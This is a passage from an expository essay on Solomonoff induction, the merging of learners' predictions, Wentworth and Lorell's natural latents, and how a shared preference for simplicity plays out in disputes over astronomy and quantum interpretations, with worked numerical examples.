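The sum includes every program p that makes the output begin with x, except those that extend a shorter program that already does so. If only three programs qualified, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, the prior of x would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. The learner's probability that a 1 follows x is P<sub>U</sub>(x1)/P<sub>U</sub>(x).

(The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 may add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then fall silent. A learner who needs proper probabilities can rescale them.)

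Let μ be the true source of the data, which can be any computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences. Some machine turns coin tosses into sequences with exactly those probabilities, and U can imitate that machine after reading a suitable prefix. Write K<sub>U</sub>(μ) for the length of the shortest such prefix. Coin tosses produce this prefix with probability 2 to the power of −K<sub>U</sub>(μ), and from then on U generates data just as the source does. Therefore

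$$P_U(x) \ge 2^{-K_U(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

for every sequence x. To turn this into a bound on errors, charge the learner −log<sub>2</sub> q bits whenever a digit appears to which the learner had given probability q. A digit expected with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one expected with probability 1/4 costs two. Probabilities multiply along the sequence, so the charges add up to −log<sub>2</sub> P<sub>U</sub>(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

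$$-\log_2 P_U(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K_U(\mu)$$

Someone who knew the source μ from the start would have a total log loss of −log<sub>2</sub> μ(x) bits on the sequence x. The Solomonoff learner's total loss is at most K<sub>U</sub>(μ) bits higher, however long the sequence becomes.

Now suppose that the source is a fixed rule that generates one particular sequence and has a complexity of 50 bits on U. A second learner uses a machine W, which needs a 300-bit interpreter to imitate U, so the complexity of the source on W is at most 350 bits. A learner makes a mistake when it gives the digit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the learner's loss, and a person who knew the rule would have no loss, so the learner with U makes at most 50 mistakes and the learner with W at most 350.

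| Digits seen | Correct predictions guaranteed on U | Correct predictions guaranteed on W |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 400 | 350 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 650 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,950 | 999,650 |

The interpreter's length hardly matters after a million digits, but after only 100 the theorem guarantees nothing. If each digit recorded one day's weather, the learner with W could be wrong for most of the first year. This is the worst case, and the learner may do much better. But a different machine could need an interpreter of 3,000 bits, or 3 million, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing until the data were correspondingly long.

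### When predictions merge

A theorem related to the bound on a learner's losses covers whether two learners come to agree. Neth takes it from a 1962 result by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It applies to two priors if neither gives probability zero to any event that has positive probability under the other. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because each is always at least a fixed fraction of the other. The two learners' predictions then merge with probability 1, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event shrinks to zero, even for events that concern the whole infinite future. If the data come from a computable source, both learners' predictions also approach the true probabilities, again with probability 1.

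A result that holds with probability 1 can still have exceptions. A fair coin could come up heads forever, and learners watching it would never arrive at the true probability of one half, but that sequence has probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other. No computer program generates these sequences, because both predictors converge on the right digits of any sequence that a program generates.

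Two predictors can disagree forever even if their total losses stay within a constant of each other. Suppose one learner gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 on even days and 0.4 on odd days, and the other does the reverse. Their total losses never differ by more than about 0.6 bits, but their predictions never get any closer.

How much this matters depends on whether the world is computable. Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate and considers a weaker claim that doesn't require it. On every sequence, whatever its origin, a Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. A learner otherwise limited to computable methods would then have little reason to regret using a Solomonoff predictor, if it could use one. But this bound only limits losses, and the example of taking turns shows that learners can have similar losses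 without making similar predictions.

Merging also has very little to do with simplicity. Sterkenburg has argued since 2016 that a Solomonoff predictor is reliable because it gives every computable source positive weight. Any prior that does so will converge on the true source, whether or not it gives the simplest one the most weight. Reversing the order of the weights on the thousand simplest sources would preserve the same guarantee in the limit.

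Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem about how the Solomonoff priors can be written. In their definition, the machine's input is a series of fair coin tosses, so shorter programs get more weight. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times in ten, programs of equal length could have very different probabilities, such as about 0.66 for 1111 and 0.0001 for 0000. Yet the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors, taken over all suitable universal machines. The preference for short programs therefore comes from one way of writing the priors, and the convergence theorem does not depend on it. If two learners merge, that is no evidence that they share a measure of simplicity, or that either of them prefers simple hypotheses.

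Merging also helps an agent less, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Young cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any way of behaving in any environment can be optimal by Solomonoff's standard on some universal machine. For instance, a machine could have a one-bit program for a world in which anyone who leaves the house suffers forever. An agent with the resulting prior would stay indoors and never collect the evidence that the world is not like that. Young points out that this is consistent with the error bounds, which are finite but can be arbitrarily large. But an agent can't rely on data to correct a bad choice of machine if that choice determines which data it gets.

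### Neth's dilemma

No computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. The usual response is to approximate it, for example by running only programs up to a certain length for a certain time. Neth argues that this undermines the appeal to merging, so a defender cannot use both.

Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. Any computable approximation to a Solomonoff prior assigns probability zero to the sequence that defeats it, but a different approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. The condition for the merging theorem then fails, and nothing guarantees that the two approximations will ever agree.

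A variation on an example of Neth's shows how far apart two learners can end up. One treats every digit as a fair coin toss. The other gives probability 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to the hypothesis that every digit is 0. Both priors are easy to compute. If the data are all 0s, the first learner always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it about 0.9995 after ten digits and gets closer to 1 as the 0s continue. They also approach maximal disagreement about whether all the remaining digits will be 0, because the first always gives this probability 0 while the second's probability approaches 1.

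This is an instance of a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth uses. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, then the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement as they learn from shared data. In the example, the second learner gave this disagreement a 50% chance from the beginning.

The two approximations might come from different machines, such as ordinary and gruesome Python, and more data may never remove the effect of that difference. They might also come from one machine with two ways of cutting the search short. So even if everyone agreed on the most natural machine, they would still have to choose a method of approximation, and data need not correct that choice.

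A defender must therefore choose between a prior that guarantees merging but that no person or computer can use, and a usable approximation that lacks the guarantee. The defender could allow only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so the permitted approximations would all rule out the same ones in advance. This is a substantive assumption about the world, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to require none.

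A referee of Neth's paper suggested that a defender could answer that the Solomonoff prior represents their actual beliefs, and that the approximations are only tools for working out what those beliefs imply. Similarly, two people can use different decimal approximations to π without disagreeing about its value. Neth replies that it is unclear whether a physical being could have an uncomputable prior, since anything it represents or acts on is presumably computable.

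The comparison with π also fails because a Solomonoff prediction, unlike π, cannot be calculated to within a chosen margin of error. The prediction is the ratio P<sub>U</sub>(x1)/P<sub>U</sub>(x), and a longer search keeps finding programs that raise the numerator, the denominator or both. Sterkenburg explains that the approximations converge to the right value in the limit, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one. A learner cannot tell how far its current prediction is from the ideal.

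I think a defender can give a better, more modest answer, which is that two computable learners will still merge on any source to which both give positive weight. In the example of the 0s, the disagreement lasted because one learner had no hypothesis on which every digit is 0. Learners who search through large, overlapping collections of programs will often both include the true source, or something close to it, and Putnam's sequences may be too contrived to matter in practice. Neth would probably accept this, having concluded that we can hope for convergence only among learners who share substantive assumptions. Bayesians who regard a prior as a personal starting point never expected wider convergence than that.

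Two learners can both count as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal without sharing such assumptions. Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for some universal machine and some limit on running time, because one can design the machine to emulate only that method within the limit. Whether two real learners agree depends on which hypotheses they can represent and how they search through them.

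### Shared predictions from different programs

Two ideal learners whose predictions have merged may still disagree about ontology. The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to each sequence of observations by adding up the contributions of all the programs that produce it, whatever their internal structure. Suppose two programs, of 40 and 43 bits on U, print the same endless sequence by different means. Together they contribute 2<sup>−40</sup> + 2<sup>−43</sup> to the prior of every initial segment of that sequence. Their predictions are permanently tied, so the odds between them stay at 8 to 1 however many digits arrive.

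Another machine could reverse the two lengths. The sum would be the same, so together the two programs would support the same predictions just as strongly, but the odds between them would be 1 to 8. The two learners could therefore disagree forever about which program is most probable. The merging theorem allows this because it concerns only the probabilities of observations.

A learner can use the prior without having beliefs about programs. Sterkenburg's theorem also shows that one can write any Solomonoff prior as a weighted mixture of sources, where a source is just an assignment of probabilities to sequences. The three models of the weather stations assign the same probabilities to every series of reports, so in this form they are a single source, and one can no longer ask which model is right.

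Both the original and the hierarchical method consider only the outputs of hypotheses, which Young counts as a limitation. Young suggests that a practical version might recognise and combine programs that make identical predictions, or compare the most successful programs to see what structure they share. Without such an addition, two learners can make the same forecasts for the valley even though one uses a program with a true state of the weather and the other uses a program in which one station copies its neighbour.

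## When equal predictions guarantee translatable concepts

Wentworth and Lorell worked out when equal predictions force two learners to share a concept. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two observables, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and assign the same probability to every pair of values. Each explains the observables with their own latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent he might use.

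### Mediation and redundancy

Both agents' latents have to explain fully how the observables hang together. This condition is called mediation. A latent Λ mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> if they are independent once its value is fixed:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

For example, the early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help predict the later rolls, but only because they give information about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias can't predict the later rolls any better by seeing the early ones, so the bias is a mediator.

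The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are each enough on their own to determine it. If the observables are two small patches from a photograph of a red bicycle's frame, either patch reveals the colour. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

Suppose two postcards from one print run show the same picture, but each has its own random serial number. The picture is redundant because either card reveals it, and it is a mediator because, once you know the picture, one card's serial number doesn't help you guess the other's. The picture is therefore a natural latent. The whole first card, including its serial number, is also a mediator, but it isn't redundant because the second card doesn't reveal that number. The picture's main colour is redundant but not a mediator, because the cards still share the picture's other details after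 you know the colour.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Suppose it were not. Then for some value of Λ, Λ′ could still vary, say between red and blue with equal probability. Because Λ′ is redundant, one person could read it off X<sub>1</sub> and another off X<sub>2</sub>, and their readings would always match. But X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ, so the two readings would also be independent and would differ half the time. This is a contradiction, so Λ must determine Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only channel between the observables, so anything present in both must have passed through it.

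Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y remain, on average, for someone who knows X. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 if Y is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. For two observables, the approximate theorem is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

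Here I(X<sub>1</sub>; X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) is the information, in bits, that the observables still share once Λ is known, and it is zero for an exact mediator. Small violations of the two conditions therefore worsen the translation only slightly.

### Natural latents as the only guarantee

Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator he uses. If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation also works in the other direction, so the two latents carry exactly the same information.

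Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob may use X<sub>1</sub> as his latent, as in the weather model where the second station copies the first, so Alice's latent must be a function of X<sub>1</sub>. He may equally well use X<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of X<sub>2</sub>, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

This half of the theorem depends on Alice having to prepare for every possible Bob, as a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell stressed. With one particular Bob, a latent that isn't natural may translate perfectly well, for instance because he uses the same one. Extra assumptions about the models can also help. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, a machine learning paper, proves that learners can recover hidden concepts from several classes of data if the classes are diverse enough.

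None of this requires the agents to prefer simple hypotheses, but such a preference can help them find a natural latent. If Bob uses the whole first postcard as his latent, he has the picture plus a useless serial number. A natural latent is a function of every other mediator, so no mediator contains less information. A learner who looks for the mediator with the least information will drop the serial number and keep the picture. In the weather models, where no latent is natural, the same preference doesn't distinguish among the first station's report, the second station's report and the true state of the valley, since each contains one bit.

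### Two batches of coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median of the flips), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same median.

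For someone who has seen only the second batch, the median of the first is still uncertain by 0.058 bits on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of such a bias is about 0.06, and the first batch's median is then uncertain by roughly one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits overall.

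Wentworth and Lorell's version of the bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Someone who knows the bias can therefore be uncertain about Carol's median by at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that the true limit is 0.058 bits, which follows from the inequality above because the first batch determines its own median.

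If Bob thinks in terms of biases and Carol in terms of medians, Bob can tell Carol almost everything she wants to know, but Carol can't do the same for Bob. A coin that came up heads 510 times and one that came up heads 900 times have the same median. By a rough calculation, the two batches still share about 3 bits of information once the median is known, so the median is not a mediator, even though it is redundant.

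### Two inductors in a bar

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends the argument to description lengths, where it depends partly on a preference for short programs. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender pours another, and it is what the customer expected. Both are ideal learners who look for the shortest description of what they have seen. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have pointed at a blue drink and received a pink one. They have no time to exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories.

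Each drink that both of them can see is a string x<sub>i</sub>. A description of the drinks has a shared part Λ and an individual part φ<sub>i</sub> for each drink, and the reference machine prints x<sub>i</sub> when given Λ and φ<sub>i</sub>. The two conditions now concern length:

- Mediation: Λ and all the individual parts together are within ε bits of the shortest description of all the drinks.
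- Redundancy: for each drink on its own, Λ and some individual part are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink.

Suppose four drinks each take 10,000 bits to describe, of which 2,000 describe a recipe they all share and 8,000 describe random details such as the positions of the bubbles. The shortest description of all four takes 2,000 + 4 × 8,000 = 34,000 bits.

| Shared part Λ | Bits for all four drinks | Bits for the second drink alone |
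|---|---|---|
| The recipe | 34,000 | 10,000 |
| The recipe and 500 bits of the first drink's details | 34,000 | 10,500 |
| The recipe without 500 of its bits | 35,500 | 10,000 |

Putting too much into Λ breaks redundancy, because the description of the second drink now includes details of the first. Leaving something out breaks mediation, because each of the four individual parts has to repeat it. Only the recipe does well in both columns. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

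$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \log K(x))$$

where x stands for all the strings together and O(…) allows for constant factors. When the customer's and the bartender's shared parts each satisfy both conditions, a short program can turn either one into the other.

When a bar serves several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender must also sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must be in the same group. The customer and the bartender will then find the same groups and, within each group, nearly the same recipe.

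### What a second machine adds

The argument assumes that both inductors use the same Turing machine. According to a footnote in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, one can allow for different machines by adding the number of bits needed to simulate one on the other to ε and ε′. The essay doesn't give the details, but one can infer them from the proof of the invariance theorem.

Let the customer use machine U and the bartender V, and let v and u again be the interpreters for V and U. To make the bartender's description run on U, put v into its shared part. This adds |v| bits once, however many drinks there are. The bartender's description was within ε bits of the shortest on V, and the shortest on V is at most |u| bits longer than the shortest on U. On U, the translated description is therefore within ε + |u| + |v| bits of the shortest. The same reasoning applies to each drink alone,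 so the inferred bound for two machines is

$$O(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + |u| + |v| + \log K(x))$$

The sum |u| + |v| is also the lead a hypothesis needs to stay ahead on both machines. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the sum is as long as the 2,000-bit recipe, so the bound guarantees nothing about the recipe. The same interpreters would probably matter little for a shared part of a million bits.

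This loss can occur if the bartender's machine has the recipe built in. The bartender's shared part could then be a single bit that calls up the recipe, and the customer, whose machine doesn't have it, could not work out 2,000 bits from that one. The two would still sort the drinks the same way, but most of the bartender's concept would be in the bartender's machine.

The probabilistic theorem does not depend on the choice of machine because it assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Learners with different machines may need a lot of data before their predictions agree, and computable learners may never reach agreement.

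### Where natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature of X<sub>1</sub> always equals some feature of X<sub>2</sub>, like the picture on the two postcards, and the observables are independent given that feature. The interesting cases are usually approximate. In a container of gas that has settled down, any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. You can learn almost nothing else about one region from another that is far enough away, because chaotic motion wipes out the details. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

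A mediator need not contain the true state of the valley, because one station's report leaves about 0.30 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about it. If each station instead took eleven independent readings a day, each as accurate as that report, one station's readings would leave only about 0.00005 bits. Bob could still use the first station's readings as his latent, but he would then know the state of the valley almost perfectly, whether or not he had a word for it. More data per observable can thus turn an optional concept into one that any mediator must contain.

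An earlier version of the theory used a looser kind of natural latent, which gave weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell dropped it after proving that the stricter kind exists wherever the looser kind does.

The version for description lengths has less support. A commenter on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* pointed out that it lacks rigorous examples, and suggested constructing one by running one complicated program on many long random inputs, which should probably work. As conceded in another reply, most sets of strings have no natural latent, because a natural latent requires anything shared by any two of the strings to be present in all of them. For example, if one drink shares its glass with a second and the second shares its colour with a third, no single latent works for all three.

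Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation attempts to handle such cases by using many latents and recording which observables each one contributes to. A model scores perfectly if, for every set of observables, the latents that contribute to the set contain no more information than the set itself. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* gives the example of 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. The latents are the centres of the clusters and groups, and the shape that all the clusters share. If two models score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other together with the broader latents above it. Agreement on a single natural latent is a special case of this result.

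The match can be even looser when the scores are imperfect. *Research directions in condensation* considers a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. One model might use the walk's position halfway through as a latent, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might cut the walk at slightly different places. The two models' latents would not correspond one to one, but a few latents from one model should approximately determine each latent of the other. The essay presents this as an expectation and lists it among the open problems.

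### Dividing the data

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that natural latents and condensation both start by assuming that the agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

If two agents divide the data into observables differently, one may be unable to recover its natural latent from the other's, even when their predictions are equal. For example, suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every four-digit sequence. The first two digits are independent coin tosses, the third copies the first, and the fourth copies the second. Alice divides the digits into a first half and a second half. The halves are identical, so her natural latent is the pair of tosses. Bob groups the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth. His two observables are independent,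 so his natural latent is a constant, which contains no information. Alice therefore cannot recover her latent from Bob's.

Even with an agreed division, the guarantee covers only the natural latent, not the rest of the ontology. As with the weather stations, two learners who both have the picture can still disagree about whether one postcard copies the other or both come from a common source. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that even when a translation exists in principle, the agents must still find it by working out which words refer to which latents.

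### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

John Wentworth proposed the much broader natural abstraction hypothesis before these theorems. It holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on some abstractions, meaning summaries that keep the information useful for prediction. The theorems would support it if the world were full of natural latents and minds tended to use them.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds form the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar to each other. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and someone who has never seen a laptop will have no concept of one. In the essay's main thought experiment, a player moves a cursor around a board of 36 black or white squares, flipping their colours, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square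 in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for each square. A program under pressure to be short would probably use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half", so a preference for simplicity would produce the abstraction.

A shared preference for simplicity would not be enough, however. Suppose a second player senses the same board in the same way and is under the same pressure to be a short program, but scores points for a white rim around a black central square. It will probably form the categories "rim" and "middle" instead, because its goal is different. If defenders of the hypothesis respond by requiring similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, they come close, according to the essay, to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

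A defender replied in the comments that only the environment has to be similar. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people were capable enough to detect them. Goals and constraints may also differ, as long as they reward fairly general abilities. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised agents use some of them, while highly capable agents need nearly all, because reasoning correctly without them would take enormous amounts of computation or data. The defender added that the hypothesis would be false if capable agents with different goals failed to converge, so it is testable in principle. Critics may find it hard to refute in practice, though, because a defender can always say that an agent that failed to converge wasn't general enough.

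Another commenter proposed putting both players on one board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, which would require the other's categories. A third noted that deafblind people come to use the same concepts as everyone else. That is good evidence that very different senses can support the same concepts, though deafblind people share most of their biology with the people who teach them.

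The mathematics of natural latents supports both sides of this dispute. If each square starts out black or white at random, independently of the others, no part of the board gives any information about any other part. The only natural latent is a constant, and "top half" comes from the scoring rule. Now suppose a spectator sees only finished boards and doesn't know which of the two players produced them. Either the left or right half of a board is enough to identify the player. Given the player, neither half gives any further information about the other, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent. Any spectator whose latent explains how the two halves are related must be able to work out who played, whatever their goals.

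Agents who act may still care about features that matter little for prediction. A commenter on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* argued that categories depend partly on what an agent values, and doubted that a theory this abstract could capture that. A customer with a nut allergy has a good reason to sort drinks by whether they contain almond syrup, even if the shortest description of everything in the bar groups them differently.

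## Physicists who agree on simplicity and disagree on theories

Physicists have far more in common than two players with different scoring rules. They learn from the same textbooks, share data and openly say they prefer simple theories. Their record is therefore evidence of how much a shared preference for simplicity leads people to agree on theories.

In his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, published in 1977, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that scientists share all five and can still reasonably choose different theories, because each criterion is vague enough for people to apply it differently and the criteria often conflict.

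### Counting circles

Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at rest in the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Earth circling the sun. Astronomers then mostly calculated where a planet would be on a given date, and this took about the same labour in both systems. Copernicus's system was simpler only in explaining the planets' broad behaviour, such as why they sometimes appear to stop and move backwards, because it needed one circle per planet for this instead of Ptolemy's two.

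A little algebra shows where the second circle comes from. Let P(t) be a planet's position relative to the sun at time t, and E(t) the Earth's. An observer on Earth sees the planet at P(t) − E(t). In the roughest version of Copernicus's system, the five planets then known have a circle each and the Earth has one, which makes six. An astronomer who keeps the Earth still has to give every planet both a circle for P(t) and a circle for −E(t), and the sun needs one too, so the total is eleven. (Both systems needed many more circles to match the observations closely.)

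The circle for −E(t) appears five times, once for each planet. Norton explains in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that Copernicans could attribute these matching motions to one cause, the Earth's motion, while in Ptolemy's system the match was a coincidence.

Simplicity can also be measured by description length. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, points out that astronomical tables record what people see from the Earth. A heliocentric program that prints them must convert sun-centred positions into Earth-centred ones. If the heliocentric and geocentric systems both fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be simpler only if it saved more bits than the conversion added.

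The Copernican and Ptolemaic systems were about equally accurate at first, and later data helped break the tie. Kepler did not make the heliocentric system clearly more accurate until more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, and Kuhn doubts that anyone would have done that work without some other reason to prefer the system. Kepler and Galileo had such a reason because they judged simplicity by the number of circles a system needed rather than by the hours of calculation it took.

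Norton objects to Kuhn calling the criteria "values", because people may choose their values freely but cannot choose which criteria lead to the truth. He argues that an appeal to simplicity is shorthand for an appeal to background facts, and that those facts justify the inference. If so, scientists who agree about what is simple may do so because they already hold the same beliefs about the world.

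### Many worlds as a shorter program

New observations eventually helped the astronomers, but they may never help physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, because the main interpretations make the same predictions.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible state. The Schrödinger equation describes how the wave function changes. Suppose an electron's wave function is divided equally between "spin up" and "spin down". According to the equation, measuring the spin produces a wave function with one part in which the instrument shows "up" and another in which it shows "down", but a physicist who looks at the instrument always sees only one result.

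The Copenhagen interpretation adds a collapse rule. At a measurement, the wave function jumps at random to one of the possible outcomes, with a probability equal to the square of the size of that outcome's amplitude (the Born rule). The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. Every possible outcome happens in a separate branch of the wave function, and each branch contains a version of the physicist who sees that outcome.

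Some theories treat collapse as a physical process that happens at a definite rate. They predict small departures from ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments could distinguish them from many-worlds, though none has yet. No experiment could distinguish many-worlds from versions of collapse that keep every prediction of ordinary quantum mechanics.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Decoherence is Simple*, argues that a theory's simplicity depends on the length of its program, not the memory that the program uses when it runs, and that many-worlds is therefore less extravagant than it looks. A many-worlds program applies the Schrödinger equation to everything, including instruments and people. The equation generates the worlds, so the program does not have to list them. A collapse program contains the same equation and a further rule. If that rule took 50 bits, the prior odds would favour many-worlds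 by 2<sup>50</sup> to 1, or about a thousand trillion to 1.

Two arguments support measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of its code rather than the number of objects it implies. First, people once used Occam's razor to argue that nebulae weren't distant galaxies, because that would add so many stars to the universe, and they were wrong. Second, suppose a spaceship travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever reaching us again. Anyone who minimises the number of objects should conclude that the ship stops existing. Physicists don't conclude this, because they would need a new law to make the ship vanish.

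These are good reasons not to penalize many-worlds for each world, but they don't show that its program is shorter by enough to matter on every machine. Hutter guesses that a program for all of known physics would take about 20,000 bytes if written naively, and perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, at its shortest. Bauwens and colleagues guess that an interpreter for an everyday programming language takes at least 10,000 bits. Switching between two such languages might therefore erase even a 16,000-bit advantage, let alone one of 50 bits. In practice, though, an extra rule would probably make the program longer in any ordinary language.

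### The cost of finding the observer

The more serious reply to Yudkowsky is that a hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme is a program that outputs one observer's data. A program that only evolves the wave function produces every possible record of every experiment, and it still has to pick out that observer's record.

*Decoherence is Simple* contains the premise for this reply. It qualifies its rule about code by adding that anything a theory has to mention explicitly to fit the data counts against it. The claim that Fred Smith will win the lottery is therefore penalized more than the claim that someone will win, because it has to single out Fred Smith.

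Hutter measures a theory's complexity by adding the length of the program that generates the world to the length of the program that finds the observer in it. Both lengths matter because a very short program can print the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string, which contains every finite record anyone could have. But specifying where in the string your own record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the program explains nothing. In an ordinary large universe, finding the observer takes few bits. Hutter allows 75 bits for picking out the sun among all the stars there have ever been, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion.

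Hutter keeps this idea separate from quantum measurement, but others have extended it to many-worlds branches. Suppose a physicist measures a thousand electrons, each with an even chance of "up" or "down". A many-worlds program needs about 1,000 bits to specify which branch the physicist is in, and a collapse program needs about 1,000 bits to specify the random outcomes, so these bits don't favor either theory.

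The remaining difference is between the collapse rule and the many-worlds rule for reading a record out of a branch. The many-worlds rule has to define a branch and use the right weights. If "up" has a probability of 0.9, a code that gives every branch an equally long label takes 1,000 bits for a thousand electrons. A code that uses the Born rule takes about 469, because it gives shorter labels to more probable sequences. So the shortest many-worlds program for a long record will contain the Born rule, just as the collapse program does.

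Critics say that this brings collapse back under another name. A defender can answer that the reading rule describes the observer, not the physics, so it shouldn't count against the theory. They then disagree about whether to compare the two world programs alone or the totals that include the reading rule. The total is clearly the right quantity for predicting data, but it is less clear that it should decide which worlds exist. Until someone writes out both programs in full, we can also only guess which total is smaller.

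### A third count

Bohmian mechanics is a third interpretation with the same predictions. Particles have definite positions at all times, and an additional law, the guidance equation, specifies how they move given the wave function. Measurements have single outcomes because the particles end up in one branch of the wave function. The other branches still exist but contain no particles. Outcomes seem random only because we don't know where the particles started, so the 1,000 bits of outcomes are contained in the starting positions.

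| Item | Collapse | Many-worlds | Bohmian mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger equation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special rule for measurements | Yes | No | No |
| Particle positions and guidance equation | No | No | Yes |
| Reading off one observer's record | Take the outcome that survived | Define a branch and weight it | Look at the particles |
| Bits for 1,000 even-chance outcomes | About 1,000, for the jumps | About 1,000, for the branch | About 1,000, for the starting positions |
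| Worlds with people in them | One | Many | One |

Each interpretation avoids a complication that another one has, and its advocates tend to count that complication when they judge simplicity. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (Krizek, 2017) collects passages in which physicists and philosophers appeal to the razor. Anton Zeilinger uses it to argue for the Copenhagen interpretation, against both the many worlds and the extra machinery of Bohmian mechanics. Lev Vaidman uses it to argue for many-worlds, because Bohmian mechanics adds particle trajectories and laws for them. Oliver Passon replies for the Bohmians that their theory adds an equation of motion but removes the postulates about measurement. Nicolas Gisin once objected that many-worlds violates the razor, and someone told him to apply it to the Schrödinger equation and not to the physical world.

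Krizek found appeals to Occam's razor in nearly every pairing of these positions and concluded that the razor doesn't apply to interpretations at all. That conclusion is too strong, since each argument may be sound under its own way of counting complexity. The collection does show that people who share the simplicity criterion and know the same equations can still reach opposite verdicts. But it may overstate the role of simplicity, because someone who prefers an interpretation for other reasons can easily find a count that favours it.

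Such a collection also can't show how often physicists disagree about theories. Krizek warns against drawing quantitative conclusions from it, and a larger sample wouldn't solve the problem, because physicists write papers about the choices on which they disagree. Everyone would reject a version of quantum mechanics that gives every electron a useless serial number but always makes the same predictions as the standard version, so nobody writes a paper rejecting it.

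Agreement on simplicity is occasionally visible in the historical record. Ancient astronomers could explain the sun's uneven motion by a circle whose centre lies away from the Earth, or by a small circle carried around on a large one centred on the Earth. With the right sizes and speeds, the two constructions give identical positions. Ptolemy chose the off-centre circle for the sun because it is simpler, needing one motion instead of two.

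### Two geometries for one mechanics

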